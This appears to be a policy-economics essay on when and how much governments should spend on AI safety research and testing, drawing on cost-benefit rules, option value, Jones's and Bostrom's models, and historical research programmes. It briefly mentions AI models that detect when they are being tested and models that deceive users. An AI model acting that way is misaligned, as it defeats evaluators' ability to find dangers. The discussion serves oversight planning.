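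The usual ways of reporting uncertainty can also hide the benefit. Officials often give a central estimate and a range that covers 90% of outcomes. A disaster with a 1% chance may fall outside that range, so a programme that matters only in a disaster can look useless. The UK government acknowledges that such ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes, and tells officials to consider these in proportion. Officials must also use the errors in their past forecasts to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. AI safety programmes are too new to have much of a record of such errors. If officials halve the expected benefit to be careful, the reduction AISI must achieve in the example doubles to 0.2 points.

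A minister might accept all this and still prefer to spend the £120 million on hospitals. Early spending therefore has to do more good than the best alternative, which is a harder test than covering its own cost. Officials can't use benefit-cost ratios to choose between AI safety and hospitals, because they may use them only to compare ways of meeting the same objective. Suppose instead that a health programme could save a life for every £500,000, so that the £120 million would save 240 people now. To match that, AISI would have to prevent about 280 expected deaths in ten years' time, which raises the switching value from 0.1 to 0.4 points. The £500,000 is made up, but a real appraisal needs a figure like it.

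Two other rules have opposite effects on the case for safety research. The first counts only effects on UK residents, which weakens the case because the research can protect people everywhere, and gives each country a reason to let others pay. The second lets officials describe in words the benefits they cannot price, such as national security, and recommend a programme whose priced benefits fall short of its costs. This helps programmes against rare disasters, but it can also help weak programmes with impressive descriptions.

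The discount rate may soon change. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended 3% for standard projects and 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects that pay off most when society is doing badly, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that AI safety qualifies. The review also recommended replacing the special health rate with a value of health that grows over time, perhaps by 2% a year. If AISI's work qualified as social insurance, a death prevented in ten years would then count for about 5% more than one prevented today, and the £120 million would break even at 57 deaths instead of 70. Over a decade, the choice of rate matters far less than the probability, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

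### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does a similar calculation for human extinction. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person (about $85,000).

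In his model, a society keeps spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if somebody consumed it. That gives the formula:

s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP that goes on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption per person, and $10 million divided by $56,000 is about 180. Jones thought it plausible that effectiveness was at least 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. His lower bound is then:

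0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The full model adds diminishing returns and a limit on how much risk spending can remove. In the baseline case, humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. These figures exclude future generations, and including one the size of the present population raises optimal spending in the baseline case to 29.5% of GDP.

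Jones also worked out when a society should spend nothing. Let e be the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T the number of years, and W what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Zero is best, approximately, when:

e × T × W < 1

With the baseline values, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. It would fall below 1 if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money were a fifth as effective. When Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

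These percentages appear to be too high, because the model counts the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. On Jones's figures, a person's remaining life in ten years' time is worth about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, or about a quarter of its cost.

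Counting the lost consumption in all ten years removes T from the condition for spending nothing. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the best spending is zero. In the exact solution of the corrected model, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the best rate is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. His conclusion therefore holds at those estimates, but not at his own baseline of 1%.

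The lower bound also falls, to 1.8% of one year's GDP spread over the ten years, or 0.18% a year. In the United States that is still about $50 billion a year.

Both versions depend on effectiveness, which nobody has measured. Jones's central guess is about the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, but a ministry wants to know what the first £100 million would do. In his model the marginal return on the first dollar is finite, so spending nothing can be best. If returns followed Cook and Corlouer's x^0.3 instead, the marginal return would grow without limit as spending approached zero, and some spending would always be worthwhile. Whether a small budget is worthwhile therefore depends on the shape of the curve near zero, and neither shape is based on data. This is a good reason to distrust any precise share of GDP, but a weaker reason to spend nothing, since a ministry can only find out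 what small programmes achieve if somebody runs a few.

The model also has only one spending period. The danger comes once, at the end, and a dollar does as much good in any year, so the model can be used to estimate how much to spend but not when to spend it.

### Option value

Deciding when to spend requires a value for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, illustrated this value with land development. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but one who builds this year cannot then restore it. If people may learn in the meantime that the valley is worth more intact, leaving it alone has a benefit that the average costs and benefits do not include. This benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*,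 independently found that officials who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, described two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. A power company cannot get back the money it spends on pollution controls, which favours waiting. No one can quickly remove a pollutant that has built up in the atmosphere, which favours acting. AI policy involves both kinds. A ministry cannot recover the money it spent on salaries last year, and a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. Whether the case for waiting or for acting is stronger depends on the numbers.

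The UK government says real options analysis is useful for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities the method requires can introduce "spurious accuracy". For irreversible harms such as extinction, Freeman and Groom prefer this method to a special discount rate.

Suppose, in a two-period example, that there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will cause £1,000 million of harm unless the government has built a defence, which costs £60 million and works fully as soon as it exists. Building the defence now avoids an expected £100 million of harm, for a net gain of £40 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

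Now suppose the government will learn in five years whether the danger is real. If it waits, it pays the £60 million only in the one case in ten where it needs the defence. The expected net gain is 10% of £940 million, or £94 million. That is £54 million more than the expected net gain from building now, even though building now is also worthwhile.

However, the harm may come before the evidence. If a real danger has a 20% chance of causing harm in the first five years, the gain from waiting drops to about £75 million. Building now is better if that chance is above 57%.

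The evidence may also not appear unless somebody pays for it. The table gives the net gain in millions of pounds, without discounting, compared with never building the defence. "Early harm" means harm in the first five years if the danger is real. In the third row, the government decides in year five whether to build, knowing only whether the harm has already happened. In the last row, it pays £10 million now for tests that give a definite answer in year five.

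| Plan | No early harm | 20% chance of early harm | 60% chance of early harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, and evidence arrives free | 94 | 75 | 38 |
| Wait, and no evidence arrives | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Pay for tests now, build if they find danger | 84 | 65 | 28 |

Waiting is never better than building the defence now if no evidence arrives in the meantime. The whole £54 million advantage of waiting comes from the information, so the government should pay at most £54 million for it when early harm is impossible. The case for delaying the defence therefore depends on paying for tests now, unless somebody else will supply the evidence.

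Real tests are imperfect. If the tests detect 80% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, the plan in the last row still gains about £60 million when early harm is impossible. If they detect only half of real dangers, the plan gains £32 million, and the government would do better to build the defence at once. Missed dangers are a particular concern with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

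The defence in the example is all or nothing, but governments can often choose how much precaution to take. The prospect of learning more can then raise or lower the best amount. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, modelled a society that consumes a product whose accumulated effects may turn out to be harmful. Better information later will help people adjust, which reduces the need to hold back today. But holding back also leaves people more room to choose later, and better information will help them use that room well, which is a reason to hold back more.

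For a standard family of utility functions u, which describe how much people value consumption, the second effect wins if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

Prudence, on the left, measures how strongly uncertainty makes people save. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike the uncertainty itself. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ and people consume c, prudence is (γ+1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition is γ < 1. Jones sets γ at 2, so expected learning would justify less precaution today, unless the inability to undo the harm later outweighed this effect. The result applies to damage that people feel as lower consumption, so it doesn't apply directly to extinction. But it does show that expecting more information doesn't always justify more caution now.

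### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues say the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and too late, arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. This is a serious problem for regulation because a licensing rule, for example, imposes costs on every company it covers and can be difficult to repeal once firms and officials have organised themselves around it. Passing such a rule is like building the defence in the example, while paying for tests is like the last row of the table. Testing costs much less, the ministry can reduce the spending at the next budget, and the results help to show whether the rule is necessary. If the ministry refuses to fund testing until the evidence is stronger, it may be waiting for evidence that only testing would produce.

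Some evidence about AI risk will emerge whatever one ministry does. AI companies test their own models, other countries have testing institutes, and incidents reveal dangers. This is a reasonable argument for a small country to wait, because it may get most of the information free. But companies have an interest in reassuring results, foreign institutes may keep sensitive findings secret, and incidents provide evidence only after they happen. Also, if every country relies on others to run tests, too few will be run.

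The dilemma applies more strongly to some safety research than to testing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes work that makes a system safer from work that provides information about how safe it is. A new method for controlling AI systems may be valuable without revealing much about the size of the danger. If the danger turns out to be small, the money was wasted, as it would be on any unnecessary defence. Funding such research early is justified if it takes so long that the results would otherwise come too late, and the learning argument adds little to this justification.

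Early testing can also commit a government to the wrong tests. If a legislature writes a 2026 test into law, companies will train their models to pass it, and officials may go on trusting a pass after it has stopped being good evidence of safety. A test that misses half of real dangers was already poor value for money in the example, and ministers who believe it catches all of them may make worse decisions than they would without it. Governments can address this without waiting, by funding testers who can replace their tests and by keeping particular tests out of legislation. This works only if the ministry will abandon a test it has paid for, which is harder once staff and contractors depend on it.

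Economists have argued for learning about AI's risks before adopting it widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can learn over time how dangerous a new technology is. In the model, society does best to adopt the technology gradually. Jones summarises the work as showing that delay can be best if the costs are irreversible. Adopting AI corresponds to building on the valley in Arrow and Fisher's example.

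This argument supports slower adoption and assumes that society uses the time to learn, so it gives a ministry no reason to postpone the learning. Most finance ministries also cannot control how fast companies adopt AI. If a ministry waits to fund tests while adoption continues at full speed, it keeps its money, but society gradually loses the choice that slower adoption was supposed to protect.

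### Waiting for safety work to become more productive

Another reason to wait, which Ord and Gan also raise, is that the same work may achieve more later. Bostrom assumes this in his paper on when to deploy superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In his model, safety researchers make only moderate progress before AGI exists because they cannot study the system that will matter most. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it in their work. Progress is then very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year. It returns to roughly the earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

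Bostrom gives reasons why late work would be more productive, but no measurements. His results assume that it is, so they can't be evidence for it. He also counts only the interests of people alive today. Many of them would die of age or illness during a long delay, but might live far longer with the help of superintelligence. This is part of the reason that the best pauses in his model are often short.

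If Bostrom is right about the pattern, a funder should keep a good deal of research money for the period just after AGI arrives, but the people who will use it need to be ready by then. Suppose the fastest progress lasts three months and a ministry needs a year to recruit and train a team. If the ministry starts hiring when AGI arrives, it will miss that whole period. The shorter the productive period, the stronger the case for training people beforehand, even if most of their useful research comes later.

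Bostrom also lists ways that calls for an AI pause could backfire, and some of them apply to early spending. If a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and resist a later one that would have helped. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warnings lose credibility. A minister who wins money for AI safety by predicting a disaster before 2030 could lose credibility in the same way. The risk is smaller if the minister asks for the money to find out how large the danger is, because the research could find that it is small.

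One version of Bostrom's model includes safety tests. When AGI arrives, its developers do not know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five, so the tests usually catch extremely dangerous systems but often miss moderately dangerous ones. They still improve the expected outcome, by bringing forward the launch of systems that keep passing or by reducing the risk at launch. The improvement is small in percentage terms, partly, Bostrom says, because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive.

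He adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the two-period example, the £10 million buys nothing if ministers would build the defence whatever the testers found, or would refuse to build it even after a clear warning. A business case for evaluation capacity should therefore name the decisions the tests could change and the people who can make them.

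## What it costs to expand research quickly

In the example of plans A and B, the late plan bought less research because of an exponent that Cook had guessed. Economists have looked for evidence of such a penalty in cases where governments expanded research quickly, mostly in defence and medicine. The results are less clear than advocates of early spending might hope.

### Higher pay for the same people

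A government can double its research budget in a year, but not its supply of trained scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that a significant part of any increase goes to higher pay, because most research spending is salaries and the supply of scientists responds little to what they earn.

Goolsbee used pay data from the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these rises, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the study. That makes it less likely that a general boom in engineers' pay explains the result.

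Goolsbee concluded that, because of the pay effect, the usual estimates of how much research government money buys may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that was estimated to buy 100 units of research would have bought between 67 and 77.

A modest pay rise can have this large an effect because existing staff usually get it too. If a field has 100 researchers on £100,000 each and must raise pay by 10% to attract 20 more, its wage bill goes from £10 million to £13.2 million. Each extra researcher costs £160,000, although nobody earns more than £110,000. Some of the extra cost is a transfer from taxpayers to scientists rather than a loss to the country, but a foundation with a fixed budget still gets less research. Companies that receive no federal money also have to match the higher pay, so they do less research.

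The study measured the effect of spending more, not of spending quickly. A slow expansion also raises pay until enough new people have trained. Even if only a late, rushed programme had to raise pay, its research would cost 30% to 50% more per unit than that of an early, gradual one. Money invested at a real return of 3% a year would grow enough to cover the difference in 9 to 14 years. Higher pay is therefore a fairly good reason not to delay hiring if the danger is five years away, but a poor one if it is 20 years away.

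### The doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic biological research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stayed flat for the next two years while prices rose. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used records of budgets, jobs, grants and publications to work out how this affected biomedical research.

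Their figures allow a rough check on whether the boom raised research prices. NIH funding rose by 76% during the doubling when adjusted for consumer prices, and by 66% when adjusted for an index of biomedical research prices. Research prices therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices over the five years, or 1.2% a year. The gap was about 1.6% a year from 2004 to 2007, when funding was falling in real terms. This comparison shows no sign that the boom raised research prices, though it could miss a small or delayed effect.

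One possible reason is that laboratories could hire from abroad. Most of the growth was in postdocs, who work on temporary contracts after their doctorates, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Many of the new postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of those had trained outside the United States. A price index also can't measure weaker projects or time lost to disruption.

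The worse problems came when the growth ended:

| Standard NIH research grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, experienced applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH had about twice as much cash as in 1998 but awarded slightly fewer of these grants. It was presumably still paying for many grants awarded during the boom. The researchers the boom had brought in kept applying and had to rewrite their proposals more often. The share of successful newcomers who won with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007, although this decline had begun well before the doubling.

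Freeman and Van Reenen explain the bust with a model that economists use for factories and machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t−1)

A field of 1,000 scientists in which 5% leave each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow steadily to 1,500 in five years, it has to recruit 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that it needs only 75 a year to maintain its size, so openings for young scientists fall by more than half even without a budget cut. If the field takes 20 years to grow by the same amount, openings peak at 99 a year and then fall by about a quarter.

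Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption rises faster than the number of people or laboratories added at once. If it rises with the square of that number, completing an expansion in five years causes four times as much total disruption as spreading the same expansion over 20. They cite studies that found large adjustment costs in research generally, but they did not estimate how steeply disruption rises at the NIH.

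It is hard to tell whether the doubling produced less research than slower growth would have. American biomedical publications grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no jump to match the money. But a jump might be hard to see, because with Cook's exponent of 0.3, 66% more funding would yield only 16% more research, spread over several years. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study comparing scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one, in which winning had only a small effect on publications. But most of those grants predate the doubling, and the scientists who missed out may have found money elsewhere. Freeman and Van Reenen say they can't rule out that the money produced more and better science, because they don't know what would have happened otherwise.

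The NIH case is therefore stronger evidence against stopping suddenly than against growing fast. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising research spending smoothly towards a chosen share of GDP, and using "bridge funding" to support laboratories through sudden changes. A ministry that has to expand AI safety research quickly could avoid some of the NIH's problems by deciding beforehand what it will fund after the expansion. It could also offer more permanent posts and fewer temporary ones, though permanent posts would be harder to cut if the risk turned out to be small.

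### Persuading scientists to change subject

Training a new scientist takes years, so a funder in a hurry may try to attract established scientists from other subjects. The economist Kyle Myers estimated what this costs using competitions in which the NIH sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He inferred how much funding scientists want in exchange for moving a given distance from their own research, based on how much money each competition offered, who applied, and how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic.

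Scientists want a lot of money to change what they work on. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article about the research, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work costs roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier draft of the research, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured the change in standard deviations instead. A change of one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

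The $4 million pays for research, so the adjustment cost of getting a scientist to change subject is only the amount above what the same work would cost if a specialist did it. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) found that more productive scientists apply for the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four or five years. If the danger is ten years away, a single grant to an established professor may therefore leave little extra research capacity by then.

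The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how close the topic was to their earlier work than on money. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. This suggests why expanding quickly could be expensive. A small programme can recruit people who are already doing similar work, but one that has to grow tenfold in a year must recruit people whose work is much less related.

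The further scientists move from their earlier research, the less impact their new work tends to have. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals they cited in a new paper with those they had cited before. They found this pattern across millions of papers, in a similar analysis of patents, and among researchers who turned to Covid-19.

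People who change subject by choice may differ from those who stay, for example because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by studying events that pushed researchers out of a subject or pulled them into one. Citations are still a doubtful measure in an emergency, when a competent answer to a dull question may be worth more than an influential paper. This evidence also doesn't apply to students choosing a first subject, who have little earlier work to give up. A funder with enough time can therefore avoid most of the loss from switching subjects by training students.

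### What crash programmes achieved

Two American crash programmes suggest that expanding research quickly can be worth the cost. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran civilian research for the military during the Second World War, and Operation Warp Speed, which paid for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Its evidence comes from budgets, contracts and official histories rather than a statistical comparison.

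The wartime office's yearly spending rose from $6.2 million to $167.5 million in four years, a 27-fold increase that far exceeded the NIH doubling. It began as a committee of eight and at its peak employed nearly 1,500 people. Its contractors made major advances in radar, rockets, sonar and the mass production of penicillin, and the office ran the atomic bomb project until the army took over.

Warp Speed was also fast. It spent most of its money through a small agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, whose budget for 2014 to 2018 was less than $3 billion. By April 2021 the agency had signed Covid-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion, about three quarters of it for vaccines. Companies in the programme had vaccines in use in less than a year, compared with the previous record of four years for developing a vaccine.

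Both programmes relied heavily on work that others had done before the emergency:

| Result | What existed already | What emergency money added |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The cavity magnetron, a key component that Britain shared in autumn 1940 | A large central laboratory at MIT, and close work with the military on production and use |
| Atomic bomb | The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938–39 | Further basic research, then five production methods pursued in parallel, two of which had failed by early 1943 |
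| Covid-19 vaccines | Vaccine technologies, including Moderna's, which drew on earlier NIH-funded research | Late-stage trials, and factories and doses paid for before anyone knew which vaccines worked |

James Conant, one of the leaders of the wartime effort, wrote that the time limit meant making good use of "the basic knowledge at hand". In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) use that phrase to describe crisis research in general. They judge that earlier investment in vaccine technology seems to have been crucial in 2020. That judgment rests on history, since nobody can rerun the pandemic without the earlier research to measure the difference, but it fits the division in the table. Emergency money worked well for testing, engineering and manufacturing, which people can speed up by trying several options at once. Except for fission, it paid for little basic science.

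This supports early research, but not necessarily on a specific danger. The physicists who discovered fission were not preparing for an American bomb project, and the vaccine technologies were not funded with Covid-19 in mind. A ministry could similarly argue that ordinary computer science will supply the basic knowledge for AI safety, and that the ministry can pay for applied work later. This argument is weaker for questions that computer scientists would otherwise have no reason to study.

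The wartime office also had a head start, because President Roosevelt had set up its forerunner after the fall of France, more than 17 months before the United States entered the war. The forerunner's first budget year accounted for only about 1% of the office's total spending, but it gave the organisers time to list potential contractors and start writing contracts. A small team that knows whom to contact may be one of the cheaper things to fund early.

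Success also doesn't show that the research was cheap. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion by the end of 2021. The agency's contracts came to less than 0.2% of that, so they would have been worthwhile even at several times the normal price of research. Some of the money went to work that failed or came too late. Wartime chemists spent heavily on synthetic penicillin without success, and a new malaria drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. In 2020 researchers ran many trials of a single drug, hydroxychloroquine, partly because no one was coordinating them.

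Crash programmes can also slow other work, as Goolsbee's argument about competition for scientists predicts. During the pandemic, the number of new drug trials for other diseases fell by about 5%, a smaller drop than one might expect given how many researchers had switched subjects. Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war. The wartime office served a single customer, the military, whose officers could say what they needed and order new equipment into use. AI safety has no such customer, and a ministry might find it harder to tell whether a rushed solution works.

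### Prices of AI staff, computing and test runs

Computing for a given level of AI performance is becoming much cheaper, but running the newest models is becoming much more expensive. Governments find it hard to recruit people who can test those models, and pay for these people has probably risen, though the evidence on pay is limited.

At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted CAISI to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A bill before Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, twice its current funding, but the bill's sponsor thought it needed closer to $100 million.

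The pay gap Kratsios described could be large without growing. To show that waiting makes staff more expensive, a funder would need several years of salaries for the same kind of work, adjusted for inflation. In Goolsbee's study, the government's own spending drove up scientists' pay, but a testing institute with a budget of $10 million or even $100 million is too small to have much effect on the pay of AI specialists, which depends mainly on how much AI companies want to hire. An institute that waits will probably pay more if those companies keep expanding, but if investment in AI collapses, it may be able to hire good people cheaply, provided it still has a budget.

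For computing, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It used current and past prices from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, two organisations that track AI models. Better algorithms accounted for about a factor of 3 a year, estimated from openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning for each answer.

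The falling price of computing is a reason to delay some research. Imagine a project that costs £1 million today, with £700,000 for salaries and £300,000 for computing, and that needs a model only as capable as today's. If the trend continues, the computing will cost £30,000 to £60,000 in a year. Waiting a year is then cheaper unless pay rises by more than about 34% to 39%. A second year of waiting saves only another £27,000 to £48,000, because there is little computing cost left to save, and a pay rise of 4% to 7% would cancel that.

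Projects that need a particular model save less. The price of a given score falls partly because newer, more efficient models reach the same score, but a newer model may behave differently. Someone who wants to know whether a certain 2026 model deceives its users can't test a cheap 2027 model instead. Without the whole factor of 3 for better algorithms, the price would fall by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 a year. The true factor could be higher, because some software improvements also make existing models cheaper to run.

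The cost of testing frontier models rises over time. If the project had to use the newest model each year, its £300,000 of computing would cost between £900,000 and £5.4 million a year later. An institute with a flat budget would soon have to run fewer tests or use smaller samples. The work can also take more expert time, as it did in AISI's searches for jailbreaks.

Testing early doesn't necessarily save a ministry money, because each year's frontier model is a different product and a test of the 2026 model can't replace a test of the 2028 one. But a ministry can plan early for a testing budget that grows with the cost of the models, or get developers to agree early to supply the computing for tests of their own systems. A developer that supplies the computing gains some influence over how many tests the institute can run, so the institute also needs enough money of its own to check results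 that look too reassuring.

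## What early spending achieved against other hazards

Protection against floods, epidemics and banking crises also has to be in place before it is needed. All three have happened often enough for people to count the damage, so they offer better evidence than AI does on whether early protection is worth its cost and whether governments keep funding it in years without a disaster.

### Disaster grants and the six-to-one ratio

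*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) gives widely cited estimates of the return on mitigation, which is work that reduces the damage from future disasters. In it, the National Institute of Building Sciences examined 23 years of US federal mitigation grants. The grants paid for buying and demolishing houses on flood plains, adding storm shutters and tornado shelters, strengthening buildings against earthquakes, and clearing vegetation that could feed wildfires. They cost $27.4 billion, and the institute estimated that they would eventually save $157.9 billion, or about $6 for each dollar spent.

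Most of those savings are in the future, so the ratio is a forecast. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage, raising it above flood level avoids an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The institute assumed that buildings last 75 years and discounted future savings at 2.2% a year. Under those assumptions, saving $1,000 a year is worth about $36,600 today. If raising the house costs $6,100, the ratio of savings to cost is six to one.

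The benefits include avoided repairs, deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, temporary housing, lost business, insurers' overheads and rescue costs. The institute left out losses it couldn't price, such as family photographs and most damage to nature, which makes the ratio too low, but other choices raise it. The 2005 edition, which found a ratio of four to one for a narrower set of grants, assumed that buildings last 50 years and left out stress disorders and insurers' overheads. The newer edition assumes a longer lifespan, which alone makes a steady saving worth 21% more at a 2.2% discount rate.

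The table shows how much the ratio depends on two of these choices. The White House budget office required a 7% discount rate at the time. The rows that use this rate are rough calculations that assume a project saves the same amount every year for 75 years.

| Dollars saved per dollar spent | All grants | Wind grants |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Without deaths, injuries and stress disorders | 3.3 | 0.6 |
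| With a 7% discount rate | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| With both changes | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Preventing deaths, injuries and stress disorders accounts for 43% of the grants' total benefit, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), and 89% of the benefit of the wind grants, according to *Mitigation Saves* (2020). This is a real benefit, and often the whole purpose of a tornado shelter, but it makes the wind grants' benefit-cost ratio depend heavily on how many injuries the institute expects and the dollar value it assigns to each. All the grants together should prevent 600 deaths, worth $6 billion at $10 million a life. That is less than a tenth of the $68 billion total for casualties, and most of the rest comes from preventing about a million nonfatal injuries.

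Project selection can also inflate the ratio. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awards many of these grants, funds a project only if its estimated benefits at least equal its costs, according to the research organisation RAND. If every proposed project really returned $1 per dollar spent, but errors put half of the estimates at $0.50 and half at $1.50, FEMA would fund only the projects with the higher estimate. The institute reduced this problem by making its own estimates, but it used FEMA's flood model and drew on FEMA's benefit-cost software, so it may have repeated some of the applicants' errors.

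Estimates can also understate benefits. FEMA calculated a benefit-cost ratio of only 1.7 for the grants it approved in 2019. According to *Disaster Resilience* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, applicants may stop listing benefits once their ratio passes one, and FEMA leaves out indirect losses such as broken supply chains.

Some other ratios from the National Institute of Building Sciences cover only places where the spending would pay, including its four-to-one return on building to a higher standard than the building code requires. For infrastructure, the institute reviewed 859 grants from another agency, found 16 that dealt with natural hazards, and had enough data on 12. Route Fifty's *More Evidence Pre-Disaster Hazard Mitigation Investments Can Pay Off* (2018) gives returns for five of the road and rail projects. Four returned between $2 and $11 per dollar,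 but a bridge in New Mexico returned only 20 cents, so a good average return does not show that a particular project is worth funding.

The six-to-one ratio, often quoted in support of acting early, is good evidence for learning from a disaster that a country survives, but weaker evidence for spending before the first one. FEMA committed about $11.3 billion to mitigation between 2010 and 2018, and 88% of it went through programmes that pay out after a disaster. Most of this work therefore came before the next disaster but after an earlier one. A town that has just flooded knows which streets to protect, and it can strengthen buildings while repairing them.

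In 2018 Congress tried to make spending before disasters more regular. It created a set-aside equal to 6% of the estimated federal cost of each major disaster. FEMA used this money to pay for a new grant programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities. The programme did not depend on a yearly vote, though its funding still varied with the cost of disasters.

The set-aside produced money but did not ensure that it was spent. In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending the programme, which its acting head called "wasteful and ineffective", the radio station WDBO reports. Twenty states sued. A judge ruled in December that the termination was unlawful and in March 2026 ordered FEMA to reopen applications, and FEMA offered $1 billion. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), FEMA had legally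 committed only 22% of the $4.6 billion for which it had selected projects. Even for the first round, in 2020, it had committed only 51%.

### Pandemic preparedness before and after outbreaks

Pandemic preparedness funding pays for laboratories, disease surveillance, trained staff and stockpiles. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that an adequate system, covering poorer countries and international bodies, would cost about $31 billion a year, of which about $10.5 billion would have to be new international money.

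The sum is small next to the possible loss. If a pandemic as costly as the $16 trillion projected for Covid-19 struck the United States once every 50 years, the average loss would be $320 billion a year. The extra $10.5 billion would break even if it reduced that loss by 3.3%, or by 6.6% if such pandemics came once a century. No one has shown that the proposed spending would achieve either reduction.

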